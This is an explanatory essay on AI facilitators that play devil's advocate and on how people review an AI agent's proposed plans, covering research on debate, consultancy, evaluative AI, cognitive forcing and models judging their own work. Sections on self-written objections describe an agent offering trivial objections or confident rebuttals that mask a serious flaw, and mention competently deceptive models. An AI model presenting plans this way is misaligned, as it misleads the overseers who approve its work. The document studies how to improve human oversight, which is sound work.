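### How the software decides when to object

Suppose the manager and her colleagues discuss the merge in a group chat. The software sends their messages to a language model instructed to look for premature agreement. If it finds any, a model writes a counterargument, which the software posts to the whole group or sends privately to one member.

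The simplest way to time the objections is to count messages. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that posts after about every eight human messages. One model summarises the majority's opinion, another writes a gentle counterargument, and a final check catches objections too similar to earlier ones. The paper acknowledges that fixed timing adapts poorly, since the eighth message may come in the middle of a useful argument.

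Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a system that adapts to the discussion. It checks the chat every ten seconds. When somebody has written something new, OpenAI's GPT-5 gives each of three possible messages a score from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment:

- a summary of what the group has discussed
- a nudge to someone who has said little
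- a devil's-advocate message.

The instructions tell the model to score devil's advocacy higher when everyone agrees quickly and nobody has raised an objection or explored an alternative. The score should be lower if people already disagree, if there is no concrete proposal yet, or if the software has played devil's advocate in about the last five messages. A score of 60 to 70 means a moderate need, which is too low for the software to act on, and 80 to 100 means a strong one. The software acts only on the highest of the three scores, and only if it is above 70.

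GPT-5 then writes the message, in fewer than 75 words. If somebody posts in the meantime, the software discards the draft and scores the conversation again. In the merge discussion, three quick replies of "fine by me" might produce this:

> Everyone seems to favour deleting the duplicates tonight. Flagging them instead would keep every record. Are there customers the matching rule could confuse?

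### Arguing with an AI's recommendation

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with an older model, GPT-3.5, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Some of them had earlier found that groups follow wrong AI advice more often than individuals do, and they wanted to see whether a critic would help.

Chiang and colleagues had 350 people, in 120 groups of two or three, predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone and then saw the recommendation of a program, RiskComp. The group then discussed the case, and the majority's final answer counted. Participants did not know that the researchers had weakened RiskComp by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. In the experiment, its recommendations were correct for 37.5 per cent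 of such defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others.

Some groups had no critic. In the others, the critic opposed either RiskComp's recommendation or the majority's first view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout, challenging people whenever they argued for the position it opposed.

Only the critic that kept challenging RiskComp's recommendation made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was small, probably no more than seven percentage points, and barely significant (p = .047). It was the one significant result among twelve comparisons with the groups that had no critic, so it could easily be due to chance.

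None of the critics significantly reduced overreliance, the problem they were meant to solve. The gain in accuracy came mainly from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on, for whom its advice was already better.

The critic that posted three criticisms of RiskComp at the start, which is the closest to an objections section, made no significant difference to accuracy. In one group it asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, which was very close to the truth. But the critic, GPT-3.5, had not been told how RiskComp was trained, so it could not give the group anything to check. A newer model might ask better questions, but it would also need that information to say what was wrong.

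The groups that improved rated their own performance lower than groups in any other condition did. They had longer discussions than the groups without a critic, but rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful. A company that judged such a critic by asking employees whether it helped could switch off the only version that worked.

### Choosing a professor

Córdova and colleagues tested their adaptive system on 138 groups of three strangers, who met in an online chat to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. In this hidden-profile task, all three members knew four of each candidate's ten ratings, and each member alone knew two more. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. Before the discussion, each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one member in each group had reason to prefer the best one.

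The researchers randomly assigned the groups to have no facilitator, a facilitator that messaged each member privately, or one that messaged everyone together. GPT-5 was given the criteria but not the candidates' scores, which it received only if someone mentioned them in the chat.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups that all voted for the best candidate** | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
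| **Privately held facts shared about that candidate, out of six** | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| **Members who saw a summary** | – | 98% | 100% |
| **Members who saw a nudge** | – | 22% | 59% |
| **Members who saw a devil's-advocate message** | – | 56% | 76% |

The improvement of 24 percentage points was statistically significant for both kinds of facilitator, but its true size is uncertain because each condition had only 46 groups. It is much larger than anything Chiang and colleagues found, perhaps partly because these groups had facts to uncover, whereas every member of a group judging a defendant saw the same profile.

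However, sharing more facts can explain only part of the effect. Groups whose members received private messages did not share significantly more facts about the best candidate than groups without a facilitator, but they chose that candidate just as often as groups with a shared facilitator.

The scoring may explain some of the rest, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate, and they wrote about 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement. In some groups, no member had seen enough to make the best candidate the clear favourite. Of these, 6 of the 11 groups with a facilitator still voted unanimously for that candidate, compared with 1 of the 8 without. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the facilitator, despite its role as devil's advocate, helped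 partly by getting people to agree.

### Three interventions at once

The facilitator's success may have had little to do with dissent. Every group with a facilitator could receive summaries, nudges and devil's-advocate messages, and no group received only one kind. In the groups with private messages, 44 per cent of people never saw a devil's-advocate message.

Much of the benefit could have come from the summaries. The instructions told GPT-5 to count how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate, and the candidate with the most was the right answer. A group that had shared its facts only needed to read the count. Counting can't settle a decision about a database merge in the same way, because the households and the missing backup can't be added together.

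The shared facilitator's instructions also listed which member held information on which criteria, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. It would rarely have such a list at work. In the merge meeting, someone would first have to know that customer service knew about the households.

Researchers couldn't isolate the effect of a devil's-advocate message by comparing groups that received one with groups that didn't, either. The software sends one mainly when people agree quickly, so they would be comparing hasty groups with slower ones. To find out what dissent contributes, they would have to assign some groups to receive only summaries and nudges, and others to receive devil's advocacy as well.

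According to Córdova and colleagues, the language-model facilitator in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) got groups to share more information but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate. Córdova and colleagues think their own system may have done better because it targeted three known obstacles to pooling information. That is possible, but the two experiments together do not show which part of the design mattered.

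### One junior and three seniors

Members of the professorship groups had equal status, whereas an employee who doubts the merge may be contradicting the person who decides her bonus. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recreated some of that pressure in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors had a say in whether the junior received extra pay.

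The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe choice and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other 12, it did the same, but the junior could also privately send it objections to reword and post as its own. The seniors did not know the junior could do this.

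The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychological safety here means feeling free to disagree without being punished for it.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI's own objections | AI's objections plus the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychological safety** | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| **Feeling marginalised** | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| **Overall experience of the process** | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

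The AI's own objections made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied with both the process and the outcome, but did not make them feel safer. The relay, which was designed to protect them, made them feel less safe, less influential and less satisfied. Juniors using the relay also reported more mental effort and time pressure, since they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for it to post. They typed more, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

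The interviews suggest why the relay failed. Seniors often ignored what the AI wrote. This did not hurt the junior when the objection was the AI's own, but when the AI was relaying hers, she watched three people dismiss her idea and could not defend it without revealing that it was hers.

About 80 per cent of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference, and the AI's objections changed them little. The juniors' greater satisfaction is therefore not evidence of better decisions. Nor do these results show that the decisions were bad, because neither task had a right answer.

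Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, had reported similar benefits from AI counterarguments in 12 groups. Satisfaction rose among both seniors and juniors, while psychological safety and workload did not change significantly. The paper apparently uses the same data and is not a replication, since several of the juniors' scores and some of the interview quotations are identical. If so, the juniors who later used the relay had rated their psychological safety at about 4.8 without AI, and the drop to 3.17 was steeper than the table suggests.

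### Is a machine's dissent easier to ignore?

Nemeth's explanation for why devil's advocates are weak seems to apply even more strongly to a language model. Nobody expects to persuade the model, and it shows no courage by objecting because it risks nothing.

The seniors' behaviour fits this. One told Lee and colleagues, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Others noticed that its position changed when the group's did, which made it seem to be disagreeing for the sake of it rather than out of conviction. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, when a critic repeated itself, one participant suggested, "Let the devil dance by its own." The critics that opposed the majority made no significant difference in that experiment.

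The argument for using an AI as devil's advocate is that it can object without any group member suffering for it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that constant opposition is hard on a human team member, and proposes AI agents as an alternative. The juniors provide some support for this, because those who saw the AI raise its own objections felt less marginalised, and one said that she no longer felt like the only person who stood out. However, the low ratings that Chiang and colleagues' participants gave their teammates suggest that a group that argues more may still get on less well.

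Both views are probably right, because an objection made without effort or risk to the objector is safe for everyone but is also weak evidence that the plan is bad. An AI that objects after every eight messages is like the analyst who must object to every merge. Córdova and colleagues' system is more selective, but it reacts to quick agreement, and people also agree quickly when a plan is obviously good, so the manager can learn something from its objection about the discussion but not about the matching rule.

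A machine's dissent may therefore be most useful when it prompts somebody to mention a fact, because the fact matters regardless of who asked for it. The professorship experiment fits this explanation better than the others do, although its summaries and nudges could have had the same effect. None of these experiments compared the same objection from an AI, a colleague assigned to dissent and a colleague who sincerely disagreed, so they cannot show how much influence an objection loses when it comes from a machine, or whether a machine's objections cause bolstering.

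Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to write a short reply to the AI's objections before the group votes, so that the objections are harder to ignore. They have not tested this. The requirement would at least put the question about confusable customers to the man from customer service, who could answer it.

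## Showing reviewers the case for and against an AI's answer

An approver often reads a plan alone. Researchers have studied people in this position mostly by giving them questions with known answers, such as questions about contract law. This lets them count how often people accept a wrong answer and how often they reject a right one.

### Four ways to present an answer

The table applies the main formats to the merge.

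| Format | What the manager sees | When she decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation with supporting reasons** | "Delete the duplicates. It takes one night and needs no staff time." | After reading the recommendation |
| **Recommendation with reasons on both sides** | The same, plus "The matching rule treats different people at one address as the same person." | After reading both sides |
| **Evidence on both sides, no recommendation** | The case for and against deleting, and the case for and against flagging | After comparing the options, without knowing which the agent prefers |
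| **Own decision first, the AI's second** | The two databases and the aim of the merge, then the agent's plan | Once before she sees the plan and again afterwards |

Most plan proposals use the first format, and adding an objections section would move them to the second. Experiments often combine formats. In the experiment that comes closest to testing an objections section, people made their own guess before reading reasons on both sides.

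### Arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, as part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was GPT-3.5, the same older model that Chiang and colleagues used. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. They told participants only that the AI was right most of the time.

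Participants first guessed the answer and gave a probability that they were right. Half then read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Everyone could then question the model freely before giving a final probability. The researchers also told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference.

| | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
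| **Final accuracy** | 69% | 73% |
| **Average movement towards the model's answer (log-odds)** | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55 per cent to 71 per cent across both groups, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase that improvement. People would have done better by accepting all the model's answers, which were right 75 per cent of the time.

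The arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer. Someone who started at 50 per cent would end up about 83 per cent sure of the answer without the arguments, and about 74 per cent sure with them.

People who had read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the others. If there was no loss, the whole four-point difference in accuracy came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, which would mean a large gain of about 16 points on those questions. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison. They had planned to test whether the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, and they found no significant effect.

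Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

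The participants did not have to think of the arguments themselves, so objections written by someone else can evidently affect a reader. But the researchers also pointed out that at least one of the two arguments must contain a mistake, and encouraged participants to use the arguments as a starting point for questions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the questioning. A manager who reads an objection and then approves the plan without asking any questions might benefit less.

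### How the Brier score can get worse

The Brier score measures how close someone's probabilities are to what actually happens. For each prediction, take the probability the person gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles every score. The scores in the table above are probably doubled, because otherwise they would be worse than 0.25, which is hard to believe of people who were right about seven times in ten.

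For the single version of the score, suppose the manager reviews four merges, three sound and one bad, and gives each the same probability of being sound.

| | She gives each merge 80% | She gives each merge 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Each sound merge** | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| **The bad merge** | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| **Average over all four** | 0.19 | 0.21 |

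If she approves anything above 50 per cent, she makes the same decisions in both columns and is right three times out of four. Her score is worse in the second column because she is less sure of three sound merges. Recchia and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that the group without arguments trusted the model more and that the model was usually right.

However, the Brier score counts every merge equally, while a company might care more about a bad one. The more doubtful manager scores much better on the bad merge. The worse overall score is a real drawback of showing the arguments, but it may be acceptable when one bad plan could do far more harm than doubts about several good ones.

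### Debate and consultancy

Showing people an argument for each answer is a very short form of AI debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate relies on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones. In consultancy, which researchers use mainly as a baseline for debate, a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

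The result of that comparison depends on how experimenters assign the consultant's side. They usually make it argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believed it would score 50 per cent. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate.

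In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would have chosen. A judge who always believes a good model will therefore usually be right, which makes open consultancy much harder to beat. It is also closer to a plan proposal, since an agent argues for the plan it has chosen.

Human judges have done better with debate than with ordinary consultancy. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern leading model in which any method had beaten open consultancy. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with a similar form of debate, using weak language models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but the judges were more accurate with it when the model's preferred answer was wrong and less accurate when that answer was right.

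In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave human judges a better chance to check an open consultant. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. A separate group of ten had no help from AI.

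| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4 alone** | 75% |
| **People who read GPT-4's answer** | 74% |
| **People who read its answer and a list of points to check** | 73% |
| **Ten people with no AI help** | 73% |

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who confirmed one of its claims became surer of its conclusion. The manager did the same when she looked at ten pairs of familiar names and decided that the matching rule worked.

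The list of points made people move less towards right answers and did not help them resist wrong ones. One likely reason is that experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. An objections section meant to tell the manager what to check may have the same problem. The question "How many matched pairs have different first names?" could expose the fault in the merge, but the manager might overlook it among five questions about the timetable.

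Earlier work was more hopeful. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model did better than people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that people had answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy is sensible, but it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't. The customer service colleague still has that advantage when he knows about the households, but a manager who has only read the agent's proposal may not.

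### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the recommendation itself causes much of the problem, because people fixate on it. He imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked more than 100 people during a talk which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

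Miller proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The system gives evidence for and against each option, usually without recommending one, and the person chooses. He intends it for fairly infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where people have time to explore the options.

He distinguishes this from contrastive explanation, in which a system explains why it chose one option over another. A contrastive explanation gives only the evidence for the recommended option and against the rest. For example, an agent might tell the manager, "I rejected flagging the duplicates because it is slower." This mentions an alternative but gives the manager no reason to choose it, so a list of rejected alternatives can easily become more advocacy for the plan. To make the comparison fair, the agent would have to add that flagging keeps every record.

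Two experiments in 2024 tested evaluative AI with simple statistical models instead of language models. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system treated a feature as evidence for a price if it was more common among houses at that price than among the others. For instance, if 60 per cent of expensive houses had a modern kitchen and 30 per cent of the others did, a modern kitchen would count in favour of a high price.

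One group saw the price the model recommended and the evidence about that price. Another saw the same evidence, but not which price it referred to. The last group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence about one unnamed price | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overreliance** | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
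| **Underreliance** | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| **Brier score** | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

For the two groups that saw no recommendation, overreliance means choosing the same wrong price as the model. People who saw the evidence about all three prices had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups, and took no longer. But when the evidence strongly supported the wrong price, people tended to follow it. The researchers had also picked houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any format that makes people rely less on the model.

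*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from this approach. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. The model was correct for 15 of the 20 people from whom these four were drawn. Participants received more money for better estimates.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Average time per estimate |
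|---|---|---|
| **No AI help** | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| **The model's probability** | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| **Evidence on both sides** | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| **The model's probability and evidence on both sides** | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| **Buttons that revealed the evidence on each side** | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the order of the groups may be due to chance. The model's score was 0.178, only slightly better than that of people without help, which left little room for improvement. Each person also made only four estimates, which is a small number for judging anyone's accuracy.

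The last group came closest to what Miller had proposed, because people could choose which evidence to look at. Only 57 of the 91 looked at the evidence in every round, even though better estimates earned them more money. If a company put the objections to a merge behind a "show more" button, many managers would probably never read them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Showing reviewers the evidence doesn't ensure that they think about it. Cognitive forcing functions require a person to act or wait before accepting an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that these features reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. The 200 participants came from a crowdworking site, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer,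 some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

Miller points out that these features did not significantly improve task performance and were the ones people liked least. They helped most among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to overrely on AI. The method may therefore be least helpful to the approvers who are most likely to overrely on AI.

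Later results are mixed. In one experiment summarised by *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. But *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which covers experiments with 264 and 210 people, found that leaving out part of an explanation reduced overreliance.

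Making people decide first can also lead them to ignore good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who had already made their own judgement were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of this format at a Norwegian hospital. An AI system predicted infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos, but clinicians saw its prediction only after deciding on further treatment. They came to trust the system because they could compare its predictions with their own assessments. The study, which included nine infants, looked at how to build such a system and did not test whether the clinicians made better decisions.

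It is harder to have a reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer when that answer is a plan than when it is a diagnosis. The manager would have to work out her own way to merge the databases, which is much of the work she wanted the agent to do. It would take less work for her to read the agent's plan and then answer a question about it.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. For the merge, the first kind of question might be "What assumptions about people at the same address does the matching rule rely on?"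 and the second "What would happen if the agent flagged the duplicates instead of deleting them?"

Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so their opinions again did not match what worked. Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that combining the two kinds of question may be useless or even harmful.

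This suggests that an objections section should list the plan's assumptions, and perhaps include a question to the approver about whether they are true. Here the question for the manager could be, "Does everyone at one address count as one customer?" She would have to answer from what she knows about customers, but wouldn't need to know anything about databases.

### Fewer wrong approvals, more wrong refusals

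Several of these experiments reduced people's reliance on wrong answers without making them more accurate overall. This can happen because people who become harder to persuade also reject some right answers. When approving and refusing are the only choices, the effect on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = (share of bad plans × fall in overreliance) − (share of sound plans × rise in underreliance)

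The house-price experiment provides realistic figures for this formula. Showing the evidence about every price, instead of a recommendation and its evidence, reduced overreliance by 20.6 percentage points and increased underreliance by 6.6. Suppose managers made mistakes at the same rates when reviewing 1,000 merges, of which 250 were bad.

| | Recommendation with supporting reasons | Evidence on both sides |
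|---|---|---|
| **Bad merges approved** | 185 | 133 |
| **Sound merges refused** | 134 | 183 |
| **All wrong decisions** | 319 | 316 |
| **Accuracy** | 68.1% | 68.4% |

The managers stop 52 more bad merges but also refuse 49 more sound ones, so their accuracy hardly changes. With the same error rates, accuracy would rise from 54 to 61 per cent if half the merges were bad, but fall from 77 to 73 per cent if only one in ten were. This may be one reason evaluative AI helped in the house-price experiment, where the model was wrong half the time, but not in the income experiment, where it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

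These error rates come from elsewhere, and people might trust a more reliable agent more. Wrong refusals would not necessarily increase, since Recchia and colleagues found no loss of accuracy where their model was right.

Unchanged accuracy can also hide a real improvement. In the first column, the managers approve 82 per cent of sound merges and 74 per cent of bad ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. In the second, they approve 76 per cent and 53 per cent, a gap of 22 points when calculated before rounding. Their approval now depends much more on whether the merge is sound, as counterfactual sensitivity requires. Accuracy barely changes because there are three times as many sound merges as bad ones, so a small rise in the rate of wrong refusals offsets a large fall in the rate of wrong approvals.

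Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one merge in ten is bad, showing reviewers evidence on both sides would prevent about 21 wrong approvals in every 1,000 merges but cause about 59 more wrong refusals. The company would benefit only if a wrong approval did at least roughly three times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Permanently deleting real customers' records could easily be that much worse than having staff check the duplicates by hand. For a change that the company can undo in a minute, the harm from the extra refusals would probably outweigh the benefit.

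## When the proposer writes its own objections

In the experiments on reviewers, researchers chose the evidence people saw and usually knew the right answer. An agent that writes the objections to a plan it has just recommended chooses that evidence itself. The objections section can fail if the objection is missing or trivial, if a rebuttal turns it into support for the plan, or if the rejected alternatives make the plan look better than it is. Looking for objections may still improve the plan, even if the section doesn't warn the manager.

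### Three versions for the merge

Suppose the matching rule really does treat different people at one address as the same person. The agent could offer a harmless objection:

> The strongest objection is that the merge could run past six in the morning and delay the first orders.

It could raise the serious objection and answer it:

> The strongest objection is that the matching rule could confuse different people at the same address. But I tested the rule on a sample of records and it was highly reliable, so the risk is minimal.

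Or it could leave the serious objection open and explain how to check it:

> The strongest objection is that the matching rule may treat different people at one address as the same person. I have not ruled this out. Listing the matched pairs whose dates of birth differ would test it. If the rule is sound, there should be almost none. I recommend against approving the deletion if there are many.

A company that required every proposal to include "the strongest objection" would probably accept all three objections. The harmless objection is true, but the manager could deal with it by starting the merge an hour earlier. The answered objection may rest on a good test, but she can't tell without knowing which records the agent sampled. The ten pairs she once checked herself looked reliable too. Only the open objection gives her a way to test whether the rule works.

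### Recognising a flaw without stating it

A harmless objection does not always mean that the model has failed to detect the serious one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise passages and to criticise the summaries. They distinguished three abilities:

- generation, which is writing an answer
- discrimination, which is judging whether an answer has a flaw
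- critique, which is putting the flaw into words.

A model can be better at judging whether a plan has a flaw (discrimination) than at saying what the flaw is (critique). For example, an agent might give the merge plan an 80 per cent chance of containing a flaw, but mention only the timetable when asked what the flaw is.

To measure this gap, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, people judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model's estimates must contain information that is missing from its criticisms.

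On summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the criticisms did, even though people had checked whether the criticisms were valid, which should have given the criticisms an advantage. The gap was no smaller for larger models. The estimates also did better on a kind of logic puzzle, but the criticisms did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. OpenAI described the missing criticisms as problems that the models "can't or don't articulate".

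Sometimes a model may have no specific flaw to articulate. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, without finding anything wrong with the summary it is judging. Their models date from 2022, and the gap may be a different size now. If a gap remains, a proposal could list the agent's objections alongside its estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. A high estimate next to a trivial objection would give the manager a reason to keep looking.

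When the models did state flaws, people found more of them. In some of the summaries, a human writer had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to detect. Reviewers who saw up to eight criticisms written by a model found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who saw none. The share of reviewers' criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71 per cent with help and 73 per cent without), so they had not simply become fussier. But the model in this comparison was criticising summaries written by people, whereas an agent writing an objections section has to criticise its own plan.

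### Criticising its own work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether that makes a difference. He gave 14 language models the same error in one of two places, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. He then calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reached the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error and 28 per cent after its own would have a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average across the 14 models was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, so the models could often correct their own errors when prompted to look again.

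However, Tsui had inserted these errors on purpose. He also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own work, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. An outside review would therefore catch some of an agent's real mistakes but miss most of them.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models rated code patches. Models tended to rate a patch more favourably in the conversation where they had just written it than when the researchers pasted it into a new one. In one test, ratings from a new conversation ranked a working patch above a broken one about 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply, mainly because it overrated the broken patches.

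The model's rating of the patch depended mainly on where the patch appeared in the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, and neither did giving it more room to reason. An agent that writes its objections straight after its plan, in the same reply, is therefore judging the plan in the position where ratings were most biased. A company could cheaply avoid much of this bias by asking the same model for objections in a new conversation.

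Not all models show this bias. Among the audio models in *AudioProcessBench* (2026), four were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, but two were better. Training a model to criticise does not always solve the problem. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a small coding model that had such training but gained nothing from criticising its own finished answers.

A new conversation also cannot give the model facts it never had. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes this point about all feedback a model gives itself. An agent with no information about how families register may describe the shared-address problem in general terms, but it cannot know whether the problem affects six customers or six thousand.

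### When the answer does the persuading

If the agent does find the serious objection and answers it, its proposal is what communication researchers call a refutational two-sided message. A one-sided message contains only the case for a position. A two-sided message also includes an argument against the position, and a refutational one includes a rebuttal of that argument.

*Meta-analysis Comparing the Persuasiveness of One-Sided and Two-Sided Messages* (Allen, 1991) found that two-sided messages persuaded people more than one-sided ones when they refuted the opposing argument, and less when they mentioned it without answering it. A later meta-analysis, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999), found the same order. Compared with one-sided messages, the average correlation with persuasion was roughly .08 for messages that refuted the opposing argument and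 −.05 for those that left it unanswered.

These effects are small. If half of all managers approved a plan, a correlation of .08 would mean that about 54 per cent approved after reading an answered objection, compared with 46 per cent after reading no objection. The studies mostly used messages about public issues or consumer products, so the effect on someone reviewing an agent's plan could be larger or smaller.

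A rebuttal can persuade people whether or not the plan is good, and an unanswered objection can make them warier of good and bad plans alike. In the open version for the merge, the check is the part that would help the manager tell a bad plan from a sound one.

Some rebuttals are correct, so they shouldn't be banned. If the agent has already compared the dates of birth in all the matched pairs, it should tell the manager what it found, for instance "3 of the 9,000 pairs have different dates of birth, and I have attached them", rather than give a verdict such as "the risk is minimal". She can then open the three pairs and judge for herself, which the verdict alone wouldn't let her do.

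An answered objection may also make her harder to persuade later. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that reading a weak attack on a belief, together with a rebuttal, can inoculate people against stronger attacks, much as a vaccine protects against disease. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) found that inoculated people resisted later attacks more than people who had received no message. The average difference was 0.43 standard deviations, which means the average inoculated person was more resistant than about two-thirds of those who had received no message. Inoculation worked about as well against arguments that the first message had not mentioned.

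That could make even the harmless objection harmful. Suppose the agent raises the risk of a late finish and answers it by scheduling the start for ten in the evening. The next morning, the man from customer service tells the manager about the households. She has already seen one objection to the merge answered, so she may expect this one to have an answer too. The effect should be strongest if she wanted the merge all along, since inoculation protects a belief that someone already holds.

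### Alternatives that flatter the plan

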